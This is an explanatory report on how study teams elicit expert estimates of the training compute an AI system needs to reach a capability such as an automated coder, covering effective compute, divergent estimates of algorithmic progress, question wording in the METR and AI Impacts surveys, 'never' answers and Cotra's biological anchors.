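# Asking experts how much training an AI system needs to reach a given capability

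## The quantity being estimated and why experts are asked

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure in which experts state their beliefs about an unknown quantity as probabilities. Engineers and scientists use it when data are missing or can't be obtained, for instance to estimate earthquake hazard or plan nuclear waste storage. AI researchers face the same problem with the training requirement, which is the amount of training an AI system would need to reach a specified capability, given specified algorithms.

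One such question is by what factor effective compute must grow, starting from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model in late 2026, before AI can do the work of a company's software engineers. Forecasters call such an AI an automated coder. They define it as one good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Our latest work*, the publication list of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes a November 2026 test in which GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models tried real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee. These tasks came from a research institute rather than a software company, but the result suggests that the factor is above one. It doesn't show how far above.

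### Training, compute and effective compute

Training a model means running it on examples or tasks, scoring the output, and adjusting the numbers inside the model (its parameters) so that the score improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Experience is the data and practice the model learns from, counted in examples, attempts or simulated time.

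Compute and experience usually rise together. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, and Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), cites a figure of 100 billion tokens for its training. The rule gives about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later matched the model's accuracy on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of better-filtered text. Gundlach notes that some of this reduction would probably have been possible without better data, because OpenAI had made many passes over the same text.

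The same capability can require very different amounts of raw compute, depending on who trains the model and when. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. The result is the compute that older algorithms would have needed for the same performance. In an example from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a later model uses twice the compute of an earlier one, and its algorithms need only half as much compute to reach a given performance, so its effective compute is four times as large.

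The two factors can also move in opposite directions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Its effective compute was therefore higher.

The efficiency gain is usually called "algorithmic progress", but the term also covers better training data, which may account for most of the gain. The concept also fits poorly when a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it does not help a developer already at the frontier move beyond it.

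### Why nobody can look the answer up

The amount of training needed is hard to estimate because the system in question does not exist. Past systems are also limited evidence, because developers do each large training run only once, at one size and with the techniques of the day. Learning how a model would have performed at another size with the same techniques would require another training run. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* (2026), points out that records of existing models cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its time.

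Secrecy also makes efficiency harder to estimate from past models. A researcher needs each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability, but developers often withhold the compute. Public figures are scarcest for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, and the source of much recent progress. Epoch AI's counts of very large models cover only announced models whose compute the institute can estimate. Tadepalli (2026) faced a similar lack of data in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Anthropic had sorted its research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, which is close to ideal data for the question, but it published only the totals.

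Another difficulty is that the opening question mixes three kinds of unknown, which differ in whether anyone will ever learn the answer.

A future fact is something people will eventually be able to check. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. In 2029 somebody can count the models, at least roughly, and check the forecast. Whether a company has replaced its software engineers by then is also a future fact.

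Effective compute is a counterfactual quantity. If an automated coder arrives in 2029, its effective compute relative to GPT-6.2 Astra is the compute that 2026 algorithms would have needed to match the coder. Knowing the arrival date would not be enough to work out that number. Researchers could approximate it by retraining old designs at great expense, but nobody is likely to pay for a full-scale run.

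A model parameter is a number inside an equation, and it has a true value only so far as the equation describes the world. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, has a good specimen. Kwa assumes that the share of AI research tasks which AI can automate follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of effective compute:

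share automated = σ( *v* × (log *E* − log *E*ₕ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, *E* is effective compute, *E*ₕ is the level at which AI can automate half the tasks, and *v* sets how steep the rise is. Getting from half the tasks to 99% of them then takes an increase in effective compute by a factor of 99 raised to the power 1/*v*. Kwa lets 1/*v* range from 1.5 to 4.2, which gives factors from about 1,000 to about 240 million. The size of this factor is closely related to the opening question, and it depends only on *v*, which nobody has measured. Kwa describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around, which is already expert elicitation without a formal procedure.

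### What measurement can reach

A good deal is measurable all the same. When developers train the same recipe at several sizes, performance improves with compute along a fairly regular curve, known as a scaling law. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used such curves to estimate algorithmic progress. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they assumed that

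capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained to one recipe, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The result is a roughly sixfold fall in required compute each year.

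The estimate is sensitive to the slope *k*. It is fourfold using the Llama 2 models alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs and had no strong reason to exclude it. The slope also determines how much effective compute separates two existing models. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on their scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. That gap corresponds to a factor of about 16 with the Llama 2 slope of 0.20, and more than 100 with the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12.

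Controlled experiments avoid some of this, but they are small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained older and newer designs side by side. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold, but the largest experiment stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that figure rests on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. University of Chicago researchers give some reason to worry about that gap in a review published by Epoch AI. They report that, historically, the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from small versions.

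If efficiency gains depend on scale, effective compute loses some of its meaning, because the same new algorithm multiplies it by different amounts in small and large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones. Calling the evidence weak seems fair while so much of it comes from small models.

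A second gap, between benchmarks and jobs, would remain even with bigger experiments. Scaling laws don't give the benchmark score at which a company could do without its engineers. METR's note lists two key uncertainties behind its dates: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks. Measurement has made some progress on the first, but the second has to be estimated mostly by judgement.

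### How far apart the estimates are

Even on algorithmic progress, the better-measured of the two, published figures for the yearly fall in required compute differ widely. Gundlach's estimate, near the low end, is 1.6× a year. It comes from a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Every record in the competition is fully documented, which is rare, but the rules fix the data and the model's size, so the estimate excludes gains from better data or larger scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 3× a year over 2012–2023 for the compute used in initial training on text, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×. The highest estimate, 16× to 60× for 2023–2025, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually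 be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute to date, and it included post-training.

Some of these figures do cluster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because only two of the three are measurements, one of the compute for training and the other of the price of running open models. The third is an expert's guess, made by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

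Ho's Epoch AI post gathers estimates with error bars that stretch from about 1.1× to 300× a year. It sets aside a few less plausible ones, such as 30,000×, that come from lines fitted to a handful of points. Ho's own best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he says it might change from one day to the next. Suppose experts had settled the opening question and the required factor was 1,000. If training compute grows 5× a year, the safety report's figure for the largest models, the automated coder would be three years away at Ho's lower figure and fifteen months away at his upper one.

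Tadepalli's paper shows how a calculation from published data can also depend on judgement. It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra chips or researchers. One condition is that AI efficiency must grow faster than research effort, which grows at a baseline rate of 0.86 a year in logarithmic units. For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four published rates (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09), giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. The result is 0.92, and its ratio to the growth rate of research effort is 1.07, so the condition is narrowly met. Equal weights would have given 0.79 and a ratio of 0.92, narrowly missing it. One reason to favour the first rate is that it tracks the cost of running models, which is the relevant quantity for the argument. But no data fix its weight at one half, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the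 paper's result.

### Stating an uncertain answer

With a spread like this, a single number from an expert is of little use, so study teams ask for quantiles. A quantile is a value that the unknown quantity has a stated chance of falling below, and the 50% quantile is the median. If Ho's interval leaves equal chances on either side, his 10% quantile is 2× and his 90% quantile is 50×.

Such answers are useful when they are both calibrated and informative. Experts are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things turn out true, so about eighty of every hundred 80% intervals they give should contain the true value. An answer is informative if its distribution is narrow compared with that of someone who knows almost nothing. Someone who answered every question about algorithmic progress with "between 1.1× and 300×" might be right nearly every time, but the range is too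 wide to be useful. Ho's interval is a little over half as wide as that on a logarithmic scale, which is an improvement only if he isn't overconfident.

A single interval cannot show how reliable a forecaster is, and the true value of a counterfactual is never observed. METR surveyed 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments) about effective compute, and therefore compared their forecasts with their accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions. On several of the main questions, the participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

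### Who uses the estimates

Forecasters were the first to rely heavily on estimates of training requirements. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report combined an estimate of the compute needed to train something like a human brain with an estimate of algorithmic progress. The report's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. Ho's post repeats the criticism that this date was more than a decade too late because Cotra had assumed too little algorithmic progress.

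Economic modellers also need this number. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of an economy undergoing automation, uses effective compute to calculate the share of work tasks that AI can do, then uses that share to calculate output and investment. The user has to supply the training requirement for full automation.

These estimates also matter to people who write safety rules. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the United States' AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold at 10²⁶. As algorithms improve, increasingly capable models can be trained without crossing a fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites rates of progress from 3× to 60× a year. At 3×, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in about two years, and at 60× in under seven months. Lowering the threshold works only for a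 while, because the necessary training would eventually fit on small clusters of chips that no regulator monitors.

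## Wording the hypothetical question

When a question about a hypothetical system leaves something out, experts fill the gap with their own assumptions. Suppose two experts agree completely about AI, but one assumes today's algorithms and the other assumes three more years of progress, with efficiency rising tenfold each year. If a study team asks them how much compute it would take to train an automated coder, their answers will differ a thousandfold. The team will then mistake this difference in assumptions for a disagreement about AI.

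### What the question has to fix

The study team can avoid most of this confusion by settling the following points before anyone answers. In the table, pretraining means the initial training on large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

| Part of the question | What the study team has to settle |
|---|---|
| Capability | Which work the AI must do, how reliably, how fast and at what cost |
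| Judge | Who decides that the AI has reached the capability, and on what evidence |
| Algorithms | Whose methods the developer may use, and as of what date |
| Adaptation time | How long the developer has to adjust those methods to a larger scale |
| Training | Whether reinforcement learning and generated data count as well as pretraining |
| Computation at use | How much computing the finished model may do on each task |
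| Starting model and unit | FLOP, number of examples, or a multiple of a named model's training compute |
| Form of the answer | Which quantiles to give, and whether "never" is allowed |

### Rewriting a vague question

The first problem with the question "How much more compute will AI need before it can replace programmers?" is that it doesn't specify the capability precisely. "Replace" could mean doing most of a programmer's tasks or all of them, and the difference in compute may be enormous. Kwa assumed an S-shaped curve for AI research tasks, in which the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it with any finite amount of progress. Tadepalli's model has the same property. Over the range of slopes that Kwa allowed, moving the target from 99% of tasks to 99.9% multiplies the required effective compute by between 32 and about 16,000.

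The wording also matters for published models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, GATE and Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, that depend on the gap in effective compute between automating 20% and 100% of AI research and development tasks. An expert who takes 100% literally would estimate a very different quantity from one who takes it to mean "nearly everything".

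The definition of an automated coder avoids the problem, because a company might prefer its AI to its engineers well before the AI could do every last task. It still needs a condition on cost, or else a system that spends a month and a million dollars fixing each bug might arguably count. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which predicts when AI will surpass the best engineers at AI companies, adds such a condition to its measure of task length: the AI must finish a task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human. The question also needs a judge, since no company will face the choice in a hypothetical case. A first revision might be: *How much more compute will AI need before a panel of software managers agrees that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, at no more than the engineers' cost per task?*

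The question also has to specify which algorithms are used for training. Cotra's biological anchors report did this by fixing a date. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that the report's central quantity was a distribution of "2020 training computation requirements", and that Cotra forecast hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency separately. With the algorithms held constant, effective compute and actual training compute grow by the same factor, so the experts don't have to learn what "effective compute" means.

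Old methods rarely work unchanged at a much larger scale, so the imaginary developer also needs some time to adapt them. But with too much time, the developer would invent new algorithms, and the date would no longer mean anything. Study teams have set different limits. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which the research group AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year. METR allowed about three months.

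The same survey has good examples of how to state what counts as training. One question was about a system beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. The survey gave rough figures of a hundred million games of self-play for DeepMind's AlphaGo and 50,000 games for the champion Lee Sedol. Another question was about matching a human novice at an unfamiliar computer game after less than ten minutes of play, and the wording explicitly allowed the system to train on other games first. Otherwise, some respondents would have taken the ten minutes to be all of the system's training, and others only its practice on the new game.

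For the automated coder, training should include both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The computation used to run the model also needs a limit, because a model that can think for longer about each task may need less training. The cap on cost sets that limit. Avoiding technical terms with more than one meaning also helps. In Tadepalli's paper, "effective compute" refers to the computing that runs automated researchers, measured by how many human researchers it could replace. An expert who had just read the paper could easily answer METR's questions with that quantity in mind instead of the one METR meant.

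The last gap is the starting model and the unit. A multiple of GPT-6.2 Astra's training compute is easier to work with than FLOP, since an outside expert may not know how much compute OpenAI used. The full question could then read:

> In November 2026, the developers of GPT-6.2 Astra get unlimited computing power for one training run. They may use only the algorithms they already have, with three months to adapt them, and any data they can collect or generate in that time. How many times GPT-6.2 Astra's training compute (pretraining and reinforcement learning together) would the run need to produce an automated coder that costs no more per task than a human engineer? Five software managers from other companies will use the model for six months, then decide by majority whether it qualifies. First give the probability that no multiple would be enough. Then, assuming some multiple would be,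 give the multiples that have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being enough.

The data clause needs careful wording because a run with a thousand times the compute may need far more data than anyone can collect in three months. A strict clause therefore pushes experts towards answering "no factor would be enough" even if they think the algorithms would scale well. A team that cares only about the algorithms could let the developers have as much data as they want, though this would make the scenario less realistic.

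### How METR defined effective compute

METR faced the same choices in a pilot survey that it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and published in August 2025. It measured growth in effective compute in the usual way, by how many times more compute older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model, but allowed about three months to adapt the older algorithms.

The difficult part of the question is defining "match", because no single benchmark gives a fair comparison between models of very different ability. Earlier research often compared how well models predict text, but that misses improvements from post-training, such as the ability to reason. METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. This covers all kinds of improvement, but economic value depends on things outside the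 model, such as wages and the other software on the market. Two models could also be worth the same while being good at different things.

A panel also complicates the meaning of an answer, because the forecaster has to predict the judges as well as the AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem in LEAP, a later, long-running panel survey. One question was about the share of panelists who would pick a given scenario of AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities of the scenario, then corrected its report. An answer of 30% could come from a forecaster who is certain the panel will split 30 to 70, or from one who sees a 30% chance that the scenario happens and every panelist picks it.

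METR's main question was about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew by a factor of *g* each year in the earlier period, it would have to grow by at least *g*⁶ over the two years, or an average of *g*³ a year.

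Measuring against the past lets people answer without agreeing on *g*, but they may then have different thresholds in mind. Suppose training compute grew 5× a year from 2018 to 2024. A forecaster who thinks better algorithms cut the required compute by 2× a year has *g* = 10 and a threshold of a millionfold increase in two years. One who thinks the cut was 6× a year has *g* = 30 and a threshold of a 729-millionfold increase. Converting their probabilities into a forecast of effective compute therefore also requires their estimates of *g*.

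METR's introduction to the results uses another baseline, describing the acceleration as fitting the previous three years of improvement (from before ChatGPT to GPT-5) into each year. This description matches the formal question only if progress was about as fast in those three years as in 2018–2024.

### What the pilot found

The 8 experts gave the threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%, while the 10 superforecasters gave it 8%. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much and that post-training was the area most likely to accelerate.

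Participants then answered again under several hypothetical conditions. When they assumed that AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. METR concludes that learning whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The gap between the medians shrank from 12 points to 2.5, but nearly all of the change was in the superforecasters' median.

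It is hard to tell why the experts' forecasts didn't move. A condition can leave a forecast unchanged either because it seems irrelevant or because the forecaster already expected it to be met. METR found the second pattern with RE-Bench, its own set of day-long AI research tasks. Neither group thought they would learn much from scores above human level on RE-Bench, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. A study team can separate the two explanations by also asking how likely the condition is.

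Another condition was that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The clearest sign that people read the terms differently came from questions about extreme effects on society, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median was above 18% for each of the four events, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the superforecasters were split on this, so the two groups were partly forecasting the consequences of different events. They also disagreed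 about substance, since the superforecasters doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

With so few people, the medians could easily have come out differently. Later authors have also reworded the result and lost some of its meaning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives it as an "8–20% chance". Those two figures are the medians of two groups, but they look like one group's range of uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the event as fitting six years of advancement into two. That is easy to understand, but "advancement" could mean many things besides effective compute. The safety report also says that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% under the month-long-project condition, which is true only of the superforecasters.

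### Wording experiments with AI researchers

The AI Impacts survey is better evidence on wording because it was much larger and used random assignment. In October 2023, the team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. When random groups of respondents answer different versions of a question, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording.

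In one experiment, half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Logically, these are two ways of describing the same belief. But for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the group that gave years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the group that gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

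The team observed the same effect in its 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they don't know which wording is more accurate, and they give both equal weight. They also tried a less direct method, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years. That is close to the answers given in years, but the calculation ignores any acceleration and covers one field at a time, so it can't settle which wording is better.

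A second comparison produced a much larger gap. One question was about machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was about machines that can do the same for every occupation. Both told respondents to think about feasibility and not about adoption. The combined forecasts were:

| Wording | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
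|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the 50% date by 69 years. By comparison, the date for every task moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 69-year gap is odd because an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too, or be close to it.

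Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers, but they list several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking through concrete cases may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or assumed that automation required employers to adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

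The gap shows that a precise-looking median can depend heavily on wording, even when thousands of specialists answer. It doesn't show which date is closer to the truth. Because the wording differed in several ways at once, it also doesn't show which difference mattered. An experiment could test each difference separately, for example by putting the four occupations before both questions. It's also unclear whether questions about training requirements would be as sensitive to wording. Dates depend on investment and politics as well as technology, so a question about compute alone gives respondents fewer things to assume. But most people have much more practice thinking about dates than about factors of a million.

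The preprint offers some discouraging evidence about hypothetical questions on inputs. Respondents imagined that the previous decade had provided only half as much of some input, such as researcher effort, funding or the fall in computing costs, and estimated how much AI progress would have been lost. For every input, surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%, which made the team suspect that these respondents had misunderstood the question. An earlier expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), included a similar question about unlimited computing resources, and 51.2% of participants answered that progress would speed up by 100% or more. That category covers every speedup from a doubling upward, so the result is little help in judging how much compute matters.

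People seem to do better with questions about their own work. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) found the answers broadly consistent. Different measures of how much AI had changed the value of respondents' work were moderately correlated, and only 3% of respondents gave answers anomalous enough to remove. Training requirements are much further from anyone's experience, so it is sensible to write at least two versions of each main question, assign them at random, and publish the separate results before any combined median. Readers can then see whether the versions disagree widely, for example by a factor of 100.

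### When no amount would be enough

A more basic objection to these questions is that they presuppose old algorithms would reach the capability with enough compute, which may be false. The algorithms of 2018 might have stopped improving far below GPT-5's level, however large the training run. If so, the factor in METR's definition doesn't exist for that pair of models.

Tadepalli points out that standard growth models treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and argues that many copies of a weaker AI don't necessarily equal a stronger one either. The example shows that more of an input can't always make up for lower quality, though the analogy with training is imperfect because a longer training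 run changes the model itself and extra copies do not.

Breaking the comparison into short steps doesn't fully solve the problem. With enough compute, 2018 algorithms might have matched a 2019 model, 2019 algorithms a 2020 model, and so on up to GPT-5. Multiplying the yearly compute factors would then give a finite number even if no amount of compute would let 2018 algorithms match GPT-5. That number would measure the pace of progress along that path, but not how much compute 2018 algorithms would need to match GPT-5 directly.

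The usual reply is to accept "never" as an answer and give it its own probability. If *p* is the probability that no amount is enough, and *F*(*x*) is the chance that *x* is enough assuming some amount is, then

probability that *x* is enough = (1 − *p*) × *F*(*x*)

Suppose an expert gives "never" a 20% probability and, setting that possibility aside, gives a median factor of 1,000 and a 90% quantile of 100,000. The overall median is the point where *F* reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the expert's distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, that point is a factor of about 3,100. The overall 90% quantile is infinite, because even unlimited compute has only an 80% chance of being enough. The average is also infinite, so the team has to report quantiles together with *p*.

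The same split works for questions about dates, with a deadline in place of "never". Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, assuming that it does, a median year of 2050. Reporting only that the expert expects AGI by 2050 leaves out the 20% chance they gave that it won't exist before 2100.

A worse solution is to replace "never" with a very large number. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the team recorded "never" and "infinity" as 100,000,000 years; in 2022 it used the latest year given by any other respondent. The team then fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that eventually reaches 100%, so "never" became "extremely late". Grace and colleagues say that their 2023 results did not depend on the exact number. But the number could matter a great deal for training requirements. Kwa's range for getting from half of AI research tasks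 to 99% of them goes up to a factor of 240 million, so a "never" recorded as 100 million would count as more optimistic than some finite answers.

The answer "never" suits an expert who thinks the requirement is infinite, but not one who thinks the question has no definite answer, for instance because the answer depends on how clever the imaginary team is during its three months. Experts with that worry need another way to express it, or "never" will be used for any kind of doubt. For some questions, the AI Impacts survey let people answer "I don't understand", and between 2 and 22 people chose this for each scenario of future risk. A study of training requirements could offer the same option. It could also ask everyone who answers "never" for the reason, because an expert who expects the data to run out may change the answer if the developers get unlimited data, while one who expects the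 algorithms to reach a limit will not.

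## Breaking the estimate into parts

A study team can ask experts for the whole training requirement, as in the question about GPT-6.2 Astra, or ask for several smaller quantities and calculate the requirement from them. Splitting the question helps when somebody has measured some of the parts, or when each part has its own specialists. For example, a neuroscientist can estimate how much computation a brain does without knowing anything about training runs. But the team also has to choose a formula to combine the parts, and a wrong formula will give a wrong total even if the experts estimate every part correctly.

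### How errors combine

Suppose the requirement is the product of three quantities, and experts typically misjudge each by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. If the errors are independent, high and low ones tend to partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is √3 ≈ 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 54. If all three errors go the same way, the product is off by a factor of 1,000. This is a real risk when one person estimates all three quantities, because someone who is too optimistic about AI will tend to be too optimistic about each of them.

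A rough calculation shows when splitting the estimate helps. Suppose experts who estimate the total directly are typically off by a factor of about 30 (1.5 orders of magnitude). Three separate estimates do better only if each is typically within a factor of about 7 if their errors are independent, or about 3 if the errors are fully shared. If the experts can't be that accurate, the team should ask for the total.

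Errors in the parts cancel more reliably when people already know the total. Someone who knows how much compute a past training run used but overestimates the model's size will underestimate the amount of text, so the product will still be right. People can't check their estimates this way for an AI that doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows the total.

Some formulas greatly magnify an error in one part because that part appears in an exponent. The slope of the scaling law that Ho, Denain and colleagues used is an example. An expert who estimates the slope at 0.12 when it is really 0.20 is off by only 40%, but overestimates the compute needed for a one-point gain in capability by a factor of 28.

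Teams also go wrong by multiplying the quantiles of the parts. Suppose an estimate has three independent parts, each with a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale and a 90% quantile ten times its median. Multiplying the three 90% quantiles gives 1,000 times the median of the product, but the product's own 90% quantile is only about 54 times its median. The correct method is to draw a random value for each part from its distribution, multiply the values, and repeat thousands of times to get the distribution of the product. If the parts are related, the draws have to reflect that.

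### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 no AI system was close enough to human ability to extrapolate from, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used biology as a guide. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. By transformative she meant, roughly, that the AI would make the economy grow ten times as fast. Her main formula is

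training compute = *F* × *H* × *N*

Here *F* is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is a second of experience at human speed. *H* is the horizon length in subjective seconds, or how much experience it takes to learn whether one attempt went well. *N* is the number of samples, each one horizon long, that the training needs. Larger models have more parameters to adjust and therefore need more samples. Cotra estimated this relationship from existing models, and in a worked example she used

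*N* = 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸

where *P* is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters need about six times as many samples.

Her likeliest case, a horizon of hours or days, shows how the numbers fit together. She put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and allowed the model ten times as much, so *F* is 10¹⁶. From the ratio of computation to parameters in ordinary neural networks, she got about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The formula then gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, the requirement is

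10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's own median for this case is about seven times lower, at 3 × 10³⁴. She gave the inputs probability distributions instead of single values, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. The parts are also not independent. Cotra calculated *P* from *F*, so an expert who sets *F* ten times too high will get a requirement about 63 times too high.

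She considered six hypotheses, three of which use this calculation with different horizons, and gave each a weight:

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation a human brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per sample | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per sample | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
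| Medium horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per sample | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per sample | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | No estimate | 10% |

### Where Cotra used judgement

Almost every row of the table depends partly on judgement, though the figures look like biological measurements. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary, because AI systems needed far more data than people and because human technology usually costs more to make than its natural counterpart. She then ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the compute behind DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar,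 and discounted values up to 10²⁷, reasoning that some company would already have built transformative AI if so little compute were enough. This raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system like a small worm's that performed 10,000 FLOP per second. She thought researchers could improve on evolution, for instance by using smaller populations, but she didn't lower her estimate, partly because she might have missed other computation that evolution did. She described this choice as "an easy fudge".

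Cotra based the weights on judgements about both the whole and the parts. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution amount or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be. She then gave the four hypotheses requiring the least training a combined 65%, which left 15% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution. She could imagine someone giving the long-horizon amount or less only a one-third chance, which would move most of the probability to requirements above those in the first five rows.

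Horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell which of two models is better, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. The argument for a long horizon is that transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution gave animals this ability by selecting over generations that lasted months or years, so telling which of two models learns better might also take months or years of experience.

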